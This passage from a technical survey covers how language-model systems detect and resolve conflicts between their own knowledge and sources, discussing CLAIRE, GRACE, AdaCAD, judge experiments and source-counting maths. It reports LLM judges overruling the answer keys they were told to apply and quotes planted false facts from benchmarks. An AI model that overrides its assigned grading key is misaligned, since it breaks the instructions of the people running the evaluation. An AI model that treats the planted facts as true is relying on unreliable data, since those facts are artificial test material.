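Yang and colleagues measured their probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen conflicting example higher than a randomly chosen consistent one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%. For most of the six conflict types, probes on Llama 3.1 8B scored above 85% in the middle to late layers. Temporal and ambiguity conflicts became detectable earliest in the network, and misinformation and inferential conflicts later. The researchers conclude that models have a latent awareness of conflict, but an internal signal does not guarantee that the answer will mention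 the problem.

The way they built the consistent examples weakens this conclusion. For most types of conflict, they took a conflicting example and deleted passages until the rest agreed. For misinformation they kept only the accurate passages, and for ambiguity only the passages about one of the people who shared a name. The consistent inputs were therefore shorter and contained fewer documents, so a probe could have scored well partly by detecting length. A better comparison would replace the deleted passages with passages that agree with the rest.

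"Conflict" also has a broad meaning in this dataset. About half of the dataset belongs to the three types in which every passage can be true. One ambiguity example combines a passage about Peter Cusack, a musician, with one about Peter Cusack, an Australian rugby league player. A probe that separates these passages from passages about a single person has detected a shared name rather than a contradiction.

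### Searching a whole encyclopedia

Each of these methods needs someone to supply the source, but the passage that contradicts a fact in one Wikipedia article may be in an article on a different subject. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) built a system, CLAIRE, to find such passages.

CLAIRE first uses a language model to split the text into single facts. For each fact, it then runs a loop of up to ten steps. At each step, a language model reads what the search has found so far and chooses what to do next. The model can retrieve 15 passages from the rest of Wikipedia, request an explanation of an unfamiliar term, request a summary of how similarly named people, places or events differ, or report a contradiction if it has found one. CLAIRE outputs a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the fact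 is to be inconsistent with the rest of Wikipedia, together with the evidence.

A fact-checking program can usually stop when it finds one good passage, but CLAIRE has to keep searching after it finds passages that support a fact. For example, François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the title of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table elsewhere in Wikipedia dated the title to 1492, the year he was born. A program would mark 1515 as supported if it stopped at his article and as refuted if it stopped at the table.

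Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 facts sampled at random from the November 1, 2024 version of English Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of them contradicted something else in Wikipedia. This is 3.3% of the sample, with a 99% confidence interval from 1.6% to 5.0%. The researchers call 3.3% a lower bound because CLAIRE misses some contradictions. If it found only half of them, for example, the best estimate would be 6.6%. But the 3.3% figure is also subject to sampling error, so the sample only rules out rates below about 1.6%.

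The share of Wikipedia's facts that are false could differ from the share counted as inconsistent. It could be lower, because a contradiction usually involves a true statement as well as a false one and both are counted, or higher, because the count leaves out false statements that no other article contradicts.

The other 21 flags were wrong. CLAIRE wrongly flagged only about 3% of the facts that were not confirmed as contradictory (21 of 677), but real contradictions are so rare that even this low rate produced almost as many false flags as true ones. A detector's precision will look much better on a test set where a third or more of the examples conflict than it would on ordinary text.

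Eight experienced Wikipedia editors tried CLAIRE as a browser extension. Each spent 30 minutes looking for inconsistencies in one article with CLAIRE, and 30 minutes on a different article without it, using any search engine or chatbot they liked. On average they found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE, and seven of the eight reported greater confidence. All the articles came from a pool that the researchers knew to contain several inconsistencies, so the benefit may be smaller for other articles. False positives annoyed some editors. One complained that CLAIRE treated Palladian architecture as incompatible with Georgian and other styles, so it flagged every American building that an article listed as having Palladian influence.

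### Contradictions in benchmarks

Wikipedia's contradictions carry over into tests built from it. FEVEROUS is a collection of claims that annotators checked against Wikipedia's text and tables. Semnani and colleagues estimate that 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported are also contradicted somewhere in Wikipedia, so an annotator who had opened a different article might have labelled them as refuted. Their estimate for AmbigQA, whose questions are supposed to have unique answers, is 4.0%. A model can therefore lose marks for an answer that Wikipedia also gives.

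Semnani and colleagues built a test, WikiCollide, from real contradictions in Wikipedia. An earlier dataset, *WikiContradict* (2024), used 253 contradictions that Wikipedia's editors had identified, but editors have since fixed many of them. For WikiCollide, the researchers extracted 89,300 facts from important articles and kept the 1,880 for which a simple detector found apparently contradictory text. Removing badly extracted facts left 955, of which annotators judged 331 to be contradicted.

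CLAIRE's AUROC on the test half of WikiCollide was 75.1%, the highest of the automatic systems tested. This means that in about one in four random pairs of a contradicted and a consistent fact, it rated the consistent fact as more likely to be contradicted. A simpler system that searched once and then judged the results got 73.0%, so CLAIRE's loop added only about two points. These tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and current models may do better.

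WikiCollide includes only facts that a simple detector had flagged as possibly inconsistent. This makes its consistent facts harder to classify than those in a random sample, but it also makes the test easier by excluding any contradiction the detector missed. Annotators also relied on the passages that CLAIRE found, an average of 21 for each fact they judged consistent. If the contradicting passage was not among them, the annotators probably labeled the fact consistent, and a system that missed the contradiction would be marked correct.

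### Contradictions that take several steps

Some contradictions are visible only after a calculation. Wikipedia's article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer stated that his colleague Lúcio Costa was 29 in 1936. Costa's article gives his date of birth as February 27, 1902, which would have made him 34 for most of that year. To detect the conflict, a program has to find the date of birth and calculate Costa's age from it.

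Other conflicts can be detected only with a third article. Wikipedia's article on hieroglyphs dated the first decipherable Egyptian sentence to the 28th century BC, while a list of languages dated a sentence from the tomb of Seth-Peribsen to about 2690 BC, in the 27th century. The dates conflict only if both refer to the same sentence, and that information was in a separate article on writing.

Yang and colleagues found that such conflicts are also harder to detect from a model's activations. Probes scored consistently well on logic problems in which two passages stated incompatible conclusions, but worse when finding the incompatibility required working through several premises. The difference was larger for opposing viewpoints. The probes did well when passages openly affirmed or denied the same claim, but were close to guessing on news reports that described the same event with different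 emphasis. The two encyclopedias' sentences about Governor DeWine differ in a similar way.

Of the inconsistencies in WikiCollide, 54.7% are mismatched numbers and only 2.7% are indirect logical contradictions. This difference may reflect what the detectors can find more than what Wikipedia contains, because only detected inconsistencies could be counted.

### Apparent conflicts

Detectors also flag compatible statements, many of them about different things that share a name, such as the president and the trombonist called George Washington. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) defines an ambiguous question as one with valid answers that cannot all be right under a single reading, such as a question about the capital of Georgia (Tbilisi or Atlanta). A detector therefore has to establish that two answers address the same question before it can judge whether they conflict.

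Checking whether two sources describe the same person can take some research. One Wikipedia article gives 1859 as the birth year of Jonathan Browning, who worked for the family gun company, and another gives 1805 for Jonathan Browning, a gunmaker. The man born in 1805 was the other's father. CLAIRE has an action for this problem, but Semnani and colleagues found that every system they tested, including CLAIRE, often confused people or things with the same name.

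Dates cause similar trouble when the facts change. In *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs*, Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy (2026) compared answers from Wikipedia with those from Wikidata, a sister project that stores facts as database entries. For the finale of the television series *Designated Survivor*, one source gave May 16, 2018 and the other gave June 7, 2019. The earlier date was right when the series seemed to have ended after two seasons, but the later date became right after a third season.

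Statements can also differ because they use different measurements or definitions. Wikipedia put Dakar's elevation at 22 metres and Wikidata at 10, perhaps for different spots in the city. One Wikipedia article converted New York's five-cent subway fare of 1904 to $2 in 2023 money and another to $1.70, a gap that rounding may explain. No sharp line separates these cases from real conflicts. WikiCollide's annotators needed written rules to decide whether a population of 4.8 million contradicts one of 5 million. They did not count plausible rounding as a contradiction, but did count some differences in definition, which make up 10.6% of the dataset's inconsistencies.

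Estimates of how common conflicts are therefore depend on what counts as one. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* found that Google returned conflicting pages for about 25% of unambiguous questions. It counted a conflict whenever different pages led to different answers, a deliberately looser standard than contradiction. It also compared up to ten pages per question, so the 25% is not comparable with CLAIRE's 3.3%, which is a share of single facts. Conflicts were about twice as common for "how" questions (almost 40%) as for "who" questions (about 20%). For *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), experts labelled conflicts in search results by type, separating outdated pages from differences of opinion.

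Some apparent conflicts come from mistakes in the detector. Wei and colleagues had a language model translate each question into a database query, then compared the result with the answer from Wikipedia. When the query returned a value, 61.4% of the results did not match, even with the largest of their three models. Some differed only in detail, but 38.7% of all results fell into a category called "different answer", which mixes real contradictions with bad queries. For a question about the most passing yards in a single American football game, the Wikipedia answer was 554 yards, while the query returned Norm Van Brocklin, the player who threw for them. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with every one, but this check only confirmed that the labels correctly described how the two answers differed, not that the queries were correct translations of the questions.

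### Errors that nothing contradicts

If the model and the encyclopedia both give 1912 as the birth year of the composer born in 1921, a pairwise detector will label the claim as supported. The page will not change the model's predictions, a probe will have no disagreement to detect, and CLAIRE will find no inconsistency unless another article gives the right year.

Many facts also appear only once. If an encyclopedia mentions a minor official in a single article and gets his date of death wrong, searching the rest of it will not reveal the error. A larger corpus helps only if some of the added text was written by people who got the date elsewhere.

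Omissions are harder still, because a missing article, like the one Wikipedia lacked on Donna Strickland, cannot contradict anything.

### What a flag asserts

When CLAIRE flags the sentence about Lúcio Costa's age, it predicts that the sentence and his date of birth cannot both be right. This prediction depends on both articles referring to the same man and on someone having copied the facts correctly. For randomly chosen facts, people confirmed about half of such predictions.

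If a person confirms this conflict, at least one of the two statements is false, though it may not be the flagged one. A search starting from Costa's date of birth could have flagged the date instead.

CLAIRE reported no contradictions within its ten steps for 656 facts in the random sample, but this does not confirm that they are true. Some may conflict with passages it did not retrieve, and others may be false without conflicting with anything in Wikipedia.

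Removing a conflict may not remove the error. An editor could make the two articles agree by changing Costa's year of birth to 1907. CLAIRE would then have nothing to flag, but if 1902 was right, both articles would be wrong.

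## Why a detected conflict does not say who is right

The two Wikipedia articles on Lúcio Costa cannot both be right, but an editor cannot tell from the conflict alone whether to change the date of birth or the age. Likewise, when a model and an encyclopedia conflict, a reader needs further information to prefer one over the other, and elementary probability shows what kind.

### What a count of conflicts proves

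Two experts who disagree on a test can't both have a perfect score, but if they agree on every question, they could both have any score from zero to perfect. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) starts from this asymmetry and works out what else follows from the answers alone.

When a model and a reference conflict on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is wrong. If they conflict on 440 of 1,000 questions, they have made at least 440 errors between them. A user who needs both to be at least 80% accurate then knows that at least one falls short, because at that accuracy they would make at most 400 errors in total. But the count doesn't show which one, because either could have made all 440 errors, or the errors could be split between them in any proportion.

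Corrada-Emmanuel uses this logic to build alarms for language models that grade other models. In one example, GPT-4 and a group of researchers each graded 25 pairs of answers, choosing the better answer or calling a tie. The number of times each grader gave each verdict was enough to prove that at least one of them was right no more than about 46% of the time on some type of pair, but not to identify which grader. Comparing the grades with human experts' judgements identified GPT-4, which recognised only about 14% of the pairs that the experts considered ties.

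Sometimes very little outside information is enough to tell who is right. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024) describes an extreme case in which logic shows that a classifier is either right about everything or wrong about everything. Checking its answer to a single question is then enough to tell which, but someone has to know the correct answer to that question.

### From conflicts to odds

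Suppose a model is right on 80% of 1,000 yes/no questions and a reference is right on 60%, with independent errors. The next table shows the expected counts for this case and for the case where the two accuracies are swapped.

| | Model 80%, reference 60% | Model 60%, reference 80% |
|---|---|---|
| **Both right** | 480 | 480 |
| **Only the model right** | 320 | 120 |
| **Only the reference right** | 120 | 320 |
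| **Both wrong** | 80 | 80 |
| **Conflicts** | 440 | 440 |

In the first column, the model is right in 320 of the 440 conflicts, or 73%. In the second, the reference is right in that same share. The totals are identical, but the policy that suits one situation would be wrong for the other.

With the accuracies in the first column, the odds that the reference rather than the model is right in a given conflict are 120 to 320, or 3 to 8. These are the prior odds, and they come from knowing how accurate the two sources are. Bayes' rule shows how evidence about a particular conflict should change them:

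posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence, if the reference is right) / P(evidence, if the model is right)

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose a program labels half of all conflicts "severe", regardless of which side is right. The reference is right in 60 of the severe conflicts and the model in 160, so the odds are still 3 to 8. The label doesn't change the odds because its likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1.

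If the reference cites an original document in 60% of the conflicts where it is right and 15% of those where it is wrong, then among conflicts with such a citation, the reference is right in 72 and the model in 48. The citation has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the odds that the reference is right from 3:8 to 3:2. In these conflicts, a reader has more reason to believe the reference than the model, even though the reference is less accurate overall.

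Whether the two sources err independently affects only the prior odds in this calculation. If they were wrong together on 150 questions instead of 80, only the model would be right on 250 questions and only the reference on 50. The odds in favour of the reference would fall from 3:8 to 1:5. More shared errors therefore make the better source more likely to be right in the conflicts that remain.

The prior odds that the model is right also depend on the subject. Pham Van and Tran asked the downloadable model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B questions without providing any documents. On general facts from Wikidata, it was right 43.4% of the time, wrong 44.6% of the time, and declined to answer the rest. On yes/no questions about housing law, it was right 33.1% of the time and wrong 60.5%. A conflict with a legal source should therefore count more heavily against the model than a conflict about general facts,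 even if a detector cannot distinguish the two.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the source and the model can both be wrong, and the odds of one being right against the other don't show how often this happens. If the source is right in 30% of conflicts and the model in 10%, the odds favour the source by 3 to 1, but it is still wrong in 70% of them. Pham Van and Tran score a right answer as +1, a wrong one as −1 and no answer as 0. An answer with probability *q* of being right then has an expected score of *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1, so a system should give it only if *q* is above one half. In this example both probabilities are below one half, so the best choice is not to answer.

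### Why a fixed rule fails somewhere

Most systems deal with conflicts by a rule that their designers chose in advance, such as following the source. Pham Van and Tran analyse how such rules perform when the quality of the sources changes. They write π for the *context prior*, the probability, before looking at the case, that an answer given by the retrieved source is right. If a rule scores S(1) on average when every source is right and S(0) when every source is wrong, its score on a mixture is

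S(π) = π × S(1) + (1 − π) × S(0)

which is a straight line in π. This assumes that only the proportions change. Right sources must be equally easy to handle in every collection, and so must wrong ones. A collection with cruder or subtler errors would have a different S(0), and so a different line.

Someone who knew π could choose a different rule for each value of it. Suppose there are only two rules for yes/no questions, "always follow the source" and "always follow the model", and the model is right 80% of the time. Following the source scores 2π − 1, and following the model scores 0.6 regardless of π. The model is better when π is below 0.8 and the source is better above that, so the best attainable score is flat up to 0.8 and then rises. This curve is *convex*, meaning that it can bend upwards but never downwards, as is the maximum of any set of straight lines. A rule whose score is a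 straight line can touch the curve, but if the curve bends, the line must fall below it somewhere.

The proposition doesn't establish how far below. If some piece of evidence always identified the right side, one rule using it would be best at every value of the prior π, and knowing π would add nothing. The prior matters because the available evidence is usually much weaker than that.

### Signals with no direction

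The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much a page changes a model's predictions, stays the same if the predictions with and without the page are swapped. It was 0.37 when a page moved a probability of 0.9 from 1912 to 1921, and it would also be 0.37 if the page moved it from 1921 to 1912. If the composer was born in 1921, the first change corrects the model's answer and the second makes it wrong.

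Pham Van and Tran generalise this in another proposition. It covers any signal calculated from the two sets of probabilities, and any rule that uses the signal to choose between the source's answer, the model's answer and no answer. It assumes that, among conflicts, the signal has the same distribution whichever side is right. No rule that uses the signal can then beat the best rule that ignores it, which does the same thing in every conflict. If the source is right in less than half of the conflicts, and no more often than the model, then favouring the source more as the signal grows cannot raise the score.

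The conclusion follows directly from assuming a likelihood ratio of 1, but symmetry alone doesn't guarantee that ratio, because real conflicts need not come in mirror-image pairs. Suppose that a model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 when it is right but only 0.55 when it is wrong, and that reading a page always raises the probability of the page's answer to 0.9. With two candidate years, the divergence is then 0.37 when the model is right and 0.12 when it is wrong, so a large divergence would be evidence that the model is right. Only tests can show whether real models behave this way.

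### GRACE

Such a test has to keep the question and the model's knowledge the same while the source changes. Pham Van and Tran built a benchmark, GRACE, for this purpose. It takes questions from an existing collection and gives the model a small set of facts from Wikidata to answer each one. Every question comes in four versions:

- the facts are correct
- a fact needed for the answer is missing
- a false copy replaces that fact
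- the true fact and the false copy both appear

For a question about which award John Steinbeck received, the false version gives the Alabama Hall of Fame instead of the Nobel Prize. Another false version names Vladimir Lenin as the author of *The Double Helix*. GRACE grades each answer against real-world facts, so a system gets no credit for repeating a false claim.

The main tests used 675 questions and compared 13 existing methods. The table shows results for three of these methods with Llama 3.1 8B. Each score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and the middle column is the average of the other two.

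| Method | Every source right | Half of them right | Every source wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaCAD, which amplifies the source's influence | 66.8 | 2.7 | −61.5 |
| Plain reading | 55.7 | 18.3 | −19.1 |
| GenRead, which ignores the source | −6.2 | −6.2 | −6.2 |

From these numbers, AdaCAD beats plain reading only if more than about 79% of the sources are right, and ignoring the source beats plain reading only if fewer than about 17% are. None of the 13 methods did well at both ends. (Pham Van and Tran's own system, in which the user sets π, did better across most of the range.)

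The lines are straight because averaging the same records in different proportions always gives a straight line. The methods could still have scored well at both ends, which would have contradicted the theory's pessimistic prediction, but they didn't.

### What AdaCAD's weight measures

AdaCAD is a good test case because it relies on the divergence to decide how far to follow a source. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, designed it for cases like this one: a model whose training data ends in September 2022 has learned that France has hosted the Summer Olympics twice, but a page from July 2024 correctly gives three times. Models sometimes ignore such a page, so AdaCAD increases its influence. It runs the model with and without the page and gives each possible next token a new score:

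score = P(with the page) × [P(with the page) / P(without the page)]^α

The formula gives an extra boost to tokens that the page made more likely, and α sets the size of that boost. An earlier method, CAD, uses the same formula with a fixed α, usually 1 for questions of this kind. AdaCAD instead sets α to the Jensen–Shannon divergence at each token, on the theory that a large divergence means the page contains information the model lacks.

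A large divergence could also mean that the page is wrong and the model's own answer is right. Pham Van and Tran checked this on the GRACE questions with a false source. Without any source, Llama answered 267 of the 675 questions correctly and 266 incorrectly, and declined to answer 142. The average divergence was almost equal for the first two groups. After excluding responses that began with a sentence such as "There is no information" instead of a name, α at the first token was still similar, at 0.375 when Llama had answered correctly and 0.367 when it had answered incorrectly (95% interval for the difference, −0.022 to 0.037). In Qwen, the divergence was 0.169 in both groups. AdaCAD therefore favoured a false source just as strongly when the model had answered correctly without it as when it had answered incorrectly.

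However, both averages come from false sources, so this comparison doesn't test whether the divergence is the same in conflicts where the source is right and the model is wrong. The proposition's assumption requires that too.

The next table shows what happened on the 267 questions that Llama could answer unaided, when the source was false.

| Outcome | Plain reading | CAD | AdaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
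| **Right** | 12.0% | 11.2% | 12.7% |
| **No answer** | 68.2% | 40.8% | 17.6% |
| **Wrong** | 19.9% | 47.9% | 69.7% |

The share of right answers was low for all three, so a false source was enough to suppress most of what the model knew. The difference is that plain reading usually ended in no answer, while AdaCAD usually ended in a wrong one. An invented example shows how the formula can do this:

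| Start of the answer | Without the page | With the page | After AdaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right name | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| The wrong name on the page | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| "There is no information" | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

The page makes the wrong name eight times as likely and the refusal only twice as likely, which is enough for the wrong name to become more likely than the refusal. The divergence is 0.33.

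The formula probably doesn't account for the whole gap between 19.9% and 69.7%. The plain-reading prompt included an instruction to reply "INSUFFICIENT" if neither source supported an answer, whereas AdaCAD and CAD ran with the prompts from AdaCAD's code, so some of the extra refusals may come from that instruction. CAD also gave fewer wrong answers than AdaCAD, even though it amplifies the source more (AdaCAD's α can't exceed 0.693). A cleaner comparison would run AdaCAD's prompt with α set to zero.

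*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* compares AdaCAD with ordinary decoding, in which the model reads the page without amplification. When a false page contradicted something the model knew, the four models tested gave the exact right answer in only 1.0% to 5.3% of cases with ordinary decoding and 0.8% to 3.3% with AdaCAD. For example, one false page gave Lyon as the capital of France, and the models repeated it with or without AdaCAD. Amplification reduced accuracy slightly, but most of the loss came from reading the false page at all.

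Pham Van and Tran also tested whether the harm was related to α. AdaCAD scored −38.2 on the third of false sources with the lowest α and −79.1 on the third with the highest, while plain reading showed no comparable trend. This supports their account, but the trend disappeared when they averaged α over the whole answer instead of using its value at the first token. The overall pattern recurred on a second benchmark, ClashEval, which alters numbers, dates and names in documents. AdaCAD scored higher than plain reading on unaltered documents (78.9 versus 75.3) and lower on altered ones (−67.0 versus −55.0).

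These results seem to contradict Wang and colleagues, who reported that AdaCAD beat ordinary decoding by an average of 2.41 percentage points across six question-answering datasets. The datasets explain most of the discrepancy. One of them, NQ-SWAP, replaces the answer in a passage with another name and counts the replacement as correct, so it rewards a model for following a false passage. AdaCAD raised Llama 3 70B's score on NQ-SWAP from 55.7% to 70.1%. Without that dataset, the average gain over the same four models is about 0.2 points. Most of the remaining datasets supply passages known to contain the right answer, so π is close to 1 and following the source is a good rule anyway.

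### Evidence about one side

The proposition applies only to signals that are equally likely whichever side is right. A signal that describes one side, or compares the two in a way that reverses when they swap places, can have a likelihood ratio other than 1.

*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* tested both sorts of signal on cases where exactly one side was right, a comparison that GRACE's averages for false sources leave out. The researchers asked each model about each fact in three different ways without a page, and kept only the facts it got right every time or wrong every time. They then supplied a true page for the facts the model had wrong and a false page for the facts it had right, and tried to tell the two situations apart using the model's probabilities. Checking whether the most likely token had changed was barely better than guessing. A threshold on the Jensen–Shannon divergence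 did worse than either of two confidence signals: whether the page made the predictions less spread out, and whether it raised the highest probability.

Confidence helps because a model that has learned an answer tends to give it a high probability before it is given any page, so a false page can raise the maximum probability only a little. The selection of facts probably made this easier, since it removed those the model answered inconsistently.

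One decoding method gives the page more weight when the page raises the model's highest probability, and gives the model's own knowledge more weight when it doesn't. On questions where the page was false and the model knew the fact, this method got 15.8% to 33.3% exactly right, far more than AdaCAD. But Llama 3 8B, which had the best result, got 92% of these questions right when it ignored the page. The change in probability gives some indication of which source is right, but the method still lost most of the model's correct answers.

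Another kind of one-sided evidence is whether a model repeats the same claim when asked several times. Pham Van and Tran's system asks six times, assuming that facts the model has learned will appear in every answer and guesses only occasionally. This fails when the model has learned an error thoroughly. In all six runs, one model's answer gave John Maynard Smith as the doctoral adviser of the biologist Richard Dawkins, who was a student of Niko Tinbergen. A wrong birth year that most of the web repeats could appear just as consistently.

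### Planted errors and double errors

All the false sources in these experiments were artificial. GRACE's program used "George Washington" as its default wrong answer, and the name appears in that role in 101 of the 675 altered contexts. One model, when allowed to reason at length, flagged a possible data error because the musician Fela Kuti had no prominent child named George Washington. A model is more likely to reject Lenin as the author of *The Double Helix* than a birth year that is off by nine years, so confidence may be a less useful signal against ordinary mistakes.

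Planted errors also aren't copied from text the model was trained on, such as a press release. Tests that use them therefore don't measure how well these methods would perform when the model and the source both rely on the same pages.

Some natural conflicts may have no right side, such as when two pages express different opinions. *DRAGged into Conflicts* collected real search results for questions likely to produce disagreement, including questions whose answers depend on the date or place. It provides a correct answer for only some types of conflict.

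Tests of whether a method favors the right side don't cover cases where both sides are wrong. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* excludes these cases because shifting weight between two wrong answers can't produce a right one. They are common in GRACE, partly because half of its contexts are designed to have the needed fact missing or replaced. On 45.8% of the records, neither Llama alone nor Llama restricted to the source gave the right answer.

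A cautious system can decline to choose between two wrong answers if they differ. If they match, there is no conflict, so the odds calculation does not apply.

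## Rules for picking a side and how shared bias defeats them

A system that has to give one answer needs a rule for conflicts, such as following the document or taking the majority. Each rule depends on an assumption about how the sources go wrong and works where that assumption holds. But even a perfect rule could improve the answers only by a limited amount, and shared errors lower that limit.

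Suppose again that a model is right on 80% of 1,000 yes/no questions and a reference is right on 90%. Always following the reference gives 900 right answers. A rule that picked the right side in every conflict would give 980 if the errors were independent, but only 920 if they had a correlation of 0.5, because more questions would then have no right answer to pick. Shared errors also make the crude rule of always following the reference look better than it is. That rule picks the right side in 180 of 260 conflicts (69%) when errors are independent and in 120 of 140 (86%) when they are correlated. A test that scored only conflicts would therefore show an improvement, even though the rule gives 900 right answers in both cases.

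### Always the source, or always the model

Following the source is a good policy if the source is usually right when the two conflict. A hotel's price list is a better guide to its prices than anything a model learned two years ago. Following the model makes sense when the model is usually right, such as when a search returns jokes and satire about a question the model can answer. Whoever sets the policy has to know in advance which situation the system will face.

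Models without such a policy lean towards outside sources, whether or not those are right. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on multiple-choice questions about common sense and school mathematics. They added statements from a user, a document or both, each giving either the right answer or a wrong one. When a model's own answer was right and a single outside statement was wrong, the model kept its answer only 31% to 41% of the time on average. When its own answer was wrong and the statement was right, it switched to the statement's answer 78% to 90% of the time.

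Documents influenced the answers more than users did in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and dataset. An earlier experiment by Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), reported in *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, found the opposite when it put one passage in the user's question and a conflicting one in the retrieved text. Six older models, including ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama 2, were more likely to repeat an error from the user than one from the retrieved text, up to three times as likely in extreme cases. Post-training may account for part of the reversal, since Li, Chu and colleagues found that it moved the Llama family from a slight preference for users to a preference for documents. The tasks and prompts also differed. Neither experiment gave the models evidence that users or documents were more accurate.

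The format of the evidence can also matter. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, gave 12 models a text and a set of database entries, either of which was enough to answer the question. GPT-5.1's answers exactly matched the correct ones on 87% of questions when both sources were right, 52% when the text was wrong and 32% when the database entries were wrong. Models tended to follow the database entries when they had to answer immediately, but asking them to reason step by step could shift them towards the text.

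Models that grade other models' answers can have the opposite fault. They are supposed to apply the answer key even if they would have answered differently, but *Judging Against the Reference* found that many overrule it. The experimenters replaced correct keys with other answers of the same type, then asked 13 judges to grade one answer that matched the new key and one that didn't. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what it would get by rejecting every answer. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Some of the new keys were absurd because they were picked at random, but plausible wrong keys still lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 8 to 22 points.

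In another version, the experimenters took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and used its wrong answers as the key. The judge applied this key about as accurately as the original key. So a judge may overrule a false key that conflicts with its trained knowledge, but it will apply a false key that matches its own mistake.

### Counting sources

Suppose that five websites answer a yes/no question, and that each is right 70% of the time when it does its own research. Three say A and two say B. If all five worked independently, and A and B were equally likely at the start, the odds in favour of A are

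(0.7³ × 0.3²) / (0.3³ × 0.7²) = 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33 to 1

The two votes for B cancel two of the votes for A, which leaves one vote at its usual reliability. If the three sites that say A all copied the same page, they amount to one vote, and the odds become

(0.7 × 0.3²) / (0.3 × 0.7²) = 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43 to 1

so B is now more likely.

A reader usually can't tell which calculation applies. Three copies always agree, whereas three independent sites of this quality agree only 37% of the time, so the agreement is some evidence of copying. By Bayes' rule, B becomes the better answer if the probability of copying was more than about 17% before anyone looked at the answers.

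The case for counting votes goes back to Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. If voters are independent and each is right more often than not, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. *Debate or Vote* (2025) proves a similar result for language models choosing among several answers, in which a slight advantage for the right answer grows towards certainty as the number of votes increases. If five independent sites are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time. If three of them are copies of one page, they always form the majority, so it is right only 70% of the time. Adding more copies would enlarge the majority without making it more accurate. When errors are highly correlated, voting can systematically lock in wrong answers. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) credits this result to Estornell and Liu, who called it the "Tyranny of the Majority".

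Language models don't properly count the sources they read. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models conflicting tables of facts about fictional people and organisations, each attributed to an invented source. With one table each, the models tended to favour a government agency over a social media user. When a second user posted an identical table, the models switched to the users' version, and the preference moved by 34 percentage points on average. When one table carried both users' names, the preference moved by only 6 points and the models still favoured the agency. When the same user's table appeared twice, it moved by 30 points, so most of the effect came from repeating the text and very little from adding a second source.

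Telling the models to ignore repetition when choosing helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Retraining one small model and instructing it to consider credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%. In such a simple setting, software could also delete the duplicate table, but real web pages repeat each other in different words, which makes duplicates harder to remove.

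### Estimating reliability from agreement

A simple vote gives a careless source the same weight as a careful one. Weighting sources by accuracy would be better, and *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate accuracy without knowing the right answers. It does this for medical records in which nobody knows the patient's true response. The method starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's, and estimates each source's error rate as if those answers were right. It then uses the error rates to recalculate how probable each answer is, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

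The key assumption, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) puts it, is that the responses are independent once the true answer is given. Three sources and a set of yes/no questions are enough to show how agreement can then reveal accuracy. For a source with accuracy *p*, let *w* = 2*p* − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. If each source is equally accurate on questions whose answer is yes and questions whose answer is no, the rate at which two sources agree minus the rate at which they disagree is the product of their *w*s. Call this difference *m*₁₂ for sources 1 and 2, and so on. Then

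*w*₁² = *m*₁₂ × *m*₁₃ / *m*₂₃

because *w*₂ and *w*₃ cancel. Sources with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of questions, so the three differences are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. This gives *w*₁² = 0.64 and *w*₁ = 0.8, which is an accuracy of 90%, and nobody needed an answer key.

However, −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64, and it corresponds to an accuracy of 10%. If we reverse every true answer and assume that the three sources are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, they will produce the same responses with the same probabilities, so no amount of data can distinguish the two possibilities. Researchers therefore exclude one of them by assumption. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists the usual assumptions: every source is at least as good as chance, the sources are at least as good as chance on average, or one particular source is.

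This is reasonable for trained staff reading medical records. But on a question where most of the web repeats a false claim, most sources are worse than chance. The method will rate the false claim as true and lower its reliability estimates for the few sources that got the answer right.

Copying can distort the estimates even when every source is fairly accurate. Suppose the first source is right 90% of the time, the second is right 80% of the time, and the third is a copy of the second. The second and third always agree, and each agrees with the first 74% of the time. The formula then gives the second and third an accuracy of 100% and the first, which is the best source, an accuracy of 74%.

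Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, examine what can be learned without the independence assumption, which they consider implausible for models that share training text. Suppose a panel of models labels comments as toxic or harmless, and we want to know only the share that is toxic. Chen et al. prove that the labels alone are compatible with any share from 0% to 100%, because the same labels might be just as common among toxic comments as among harmless ones. This holds even if we assume that toxic comments get at least as many "toxic" labels as harmless ones.

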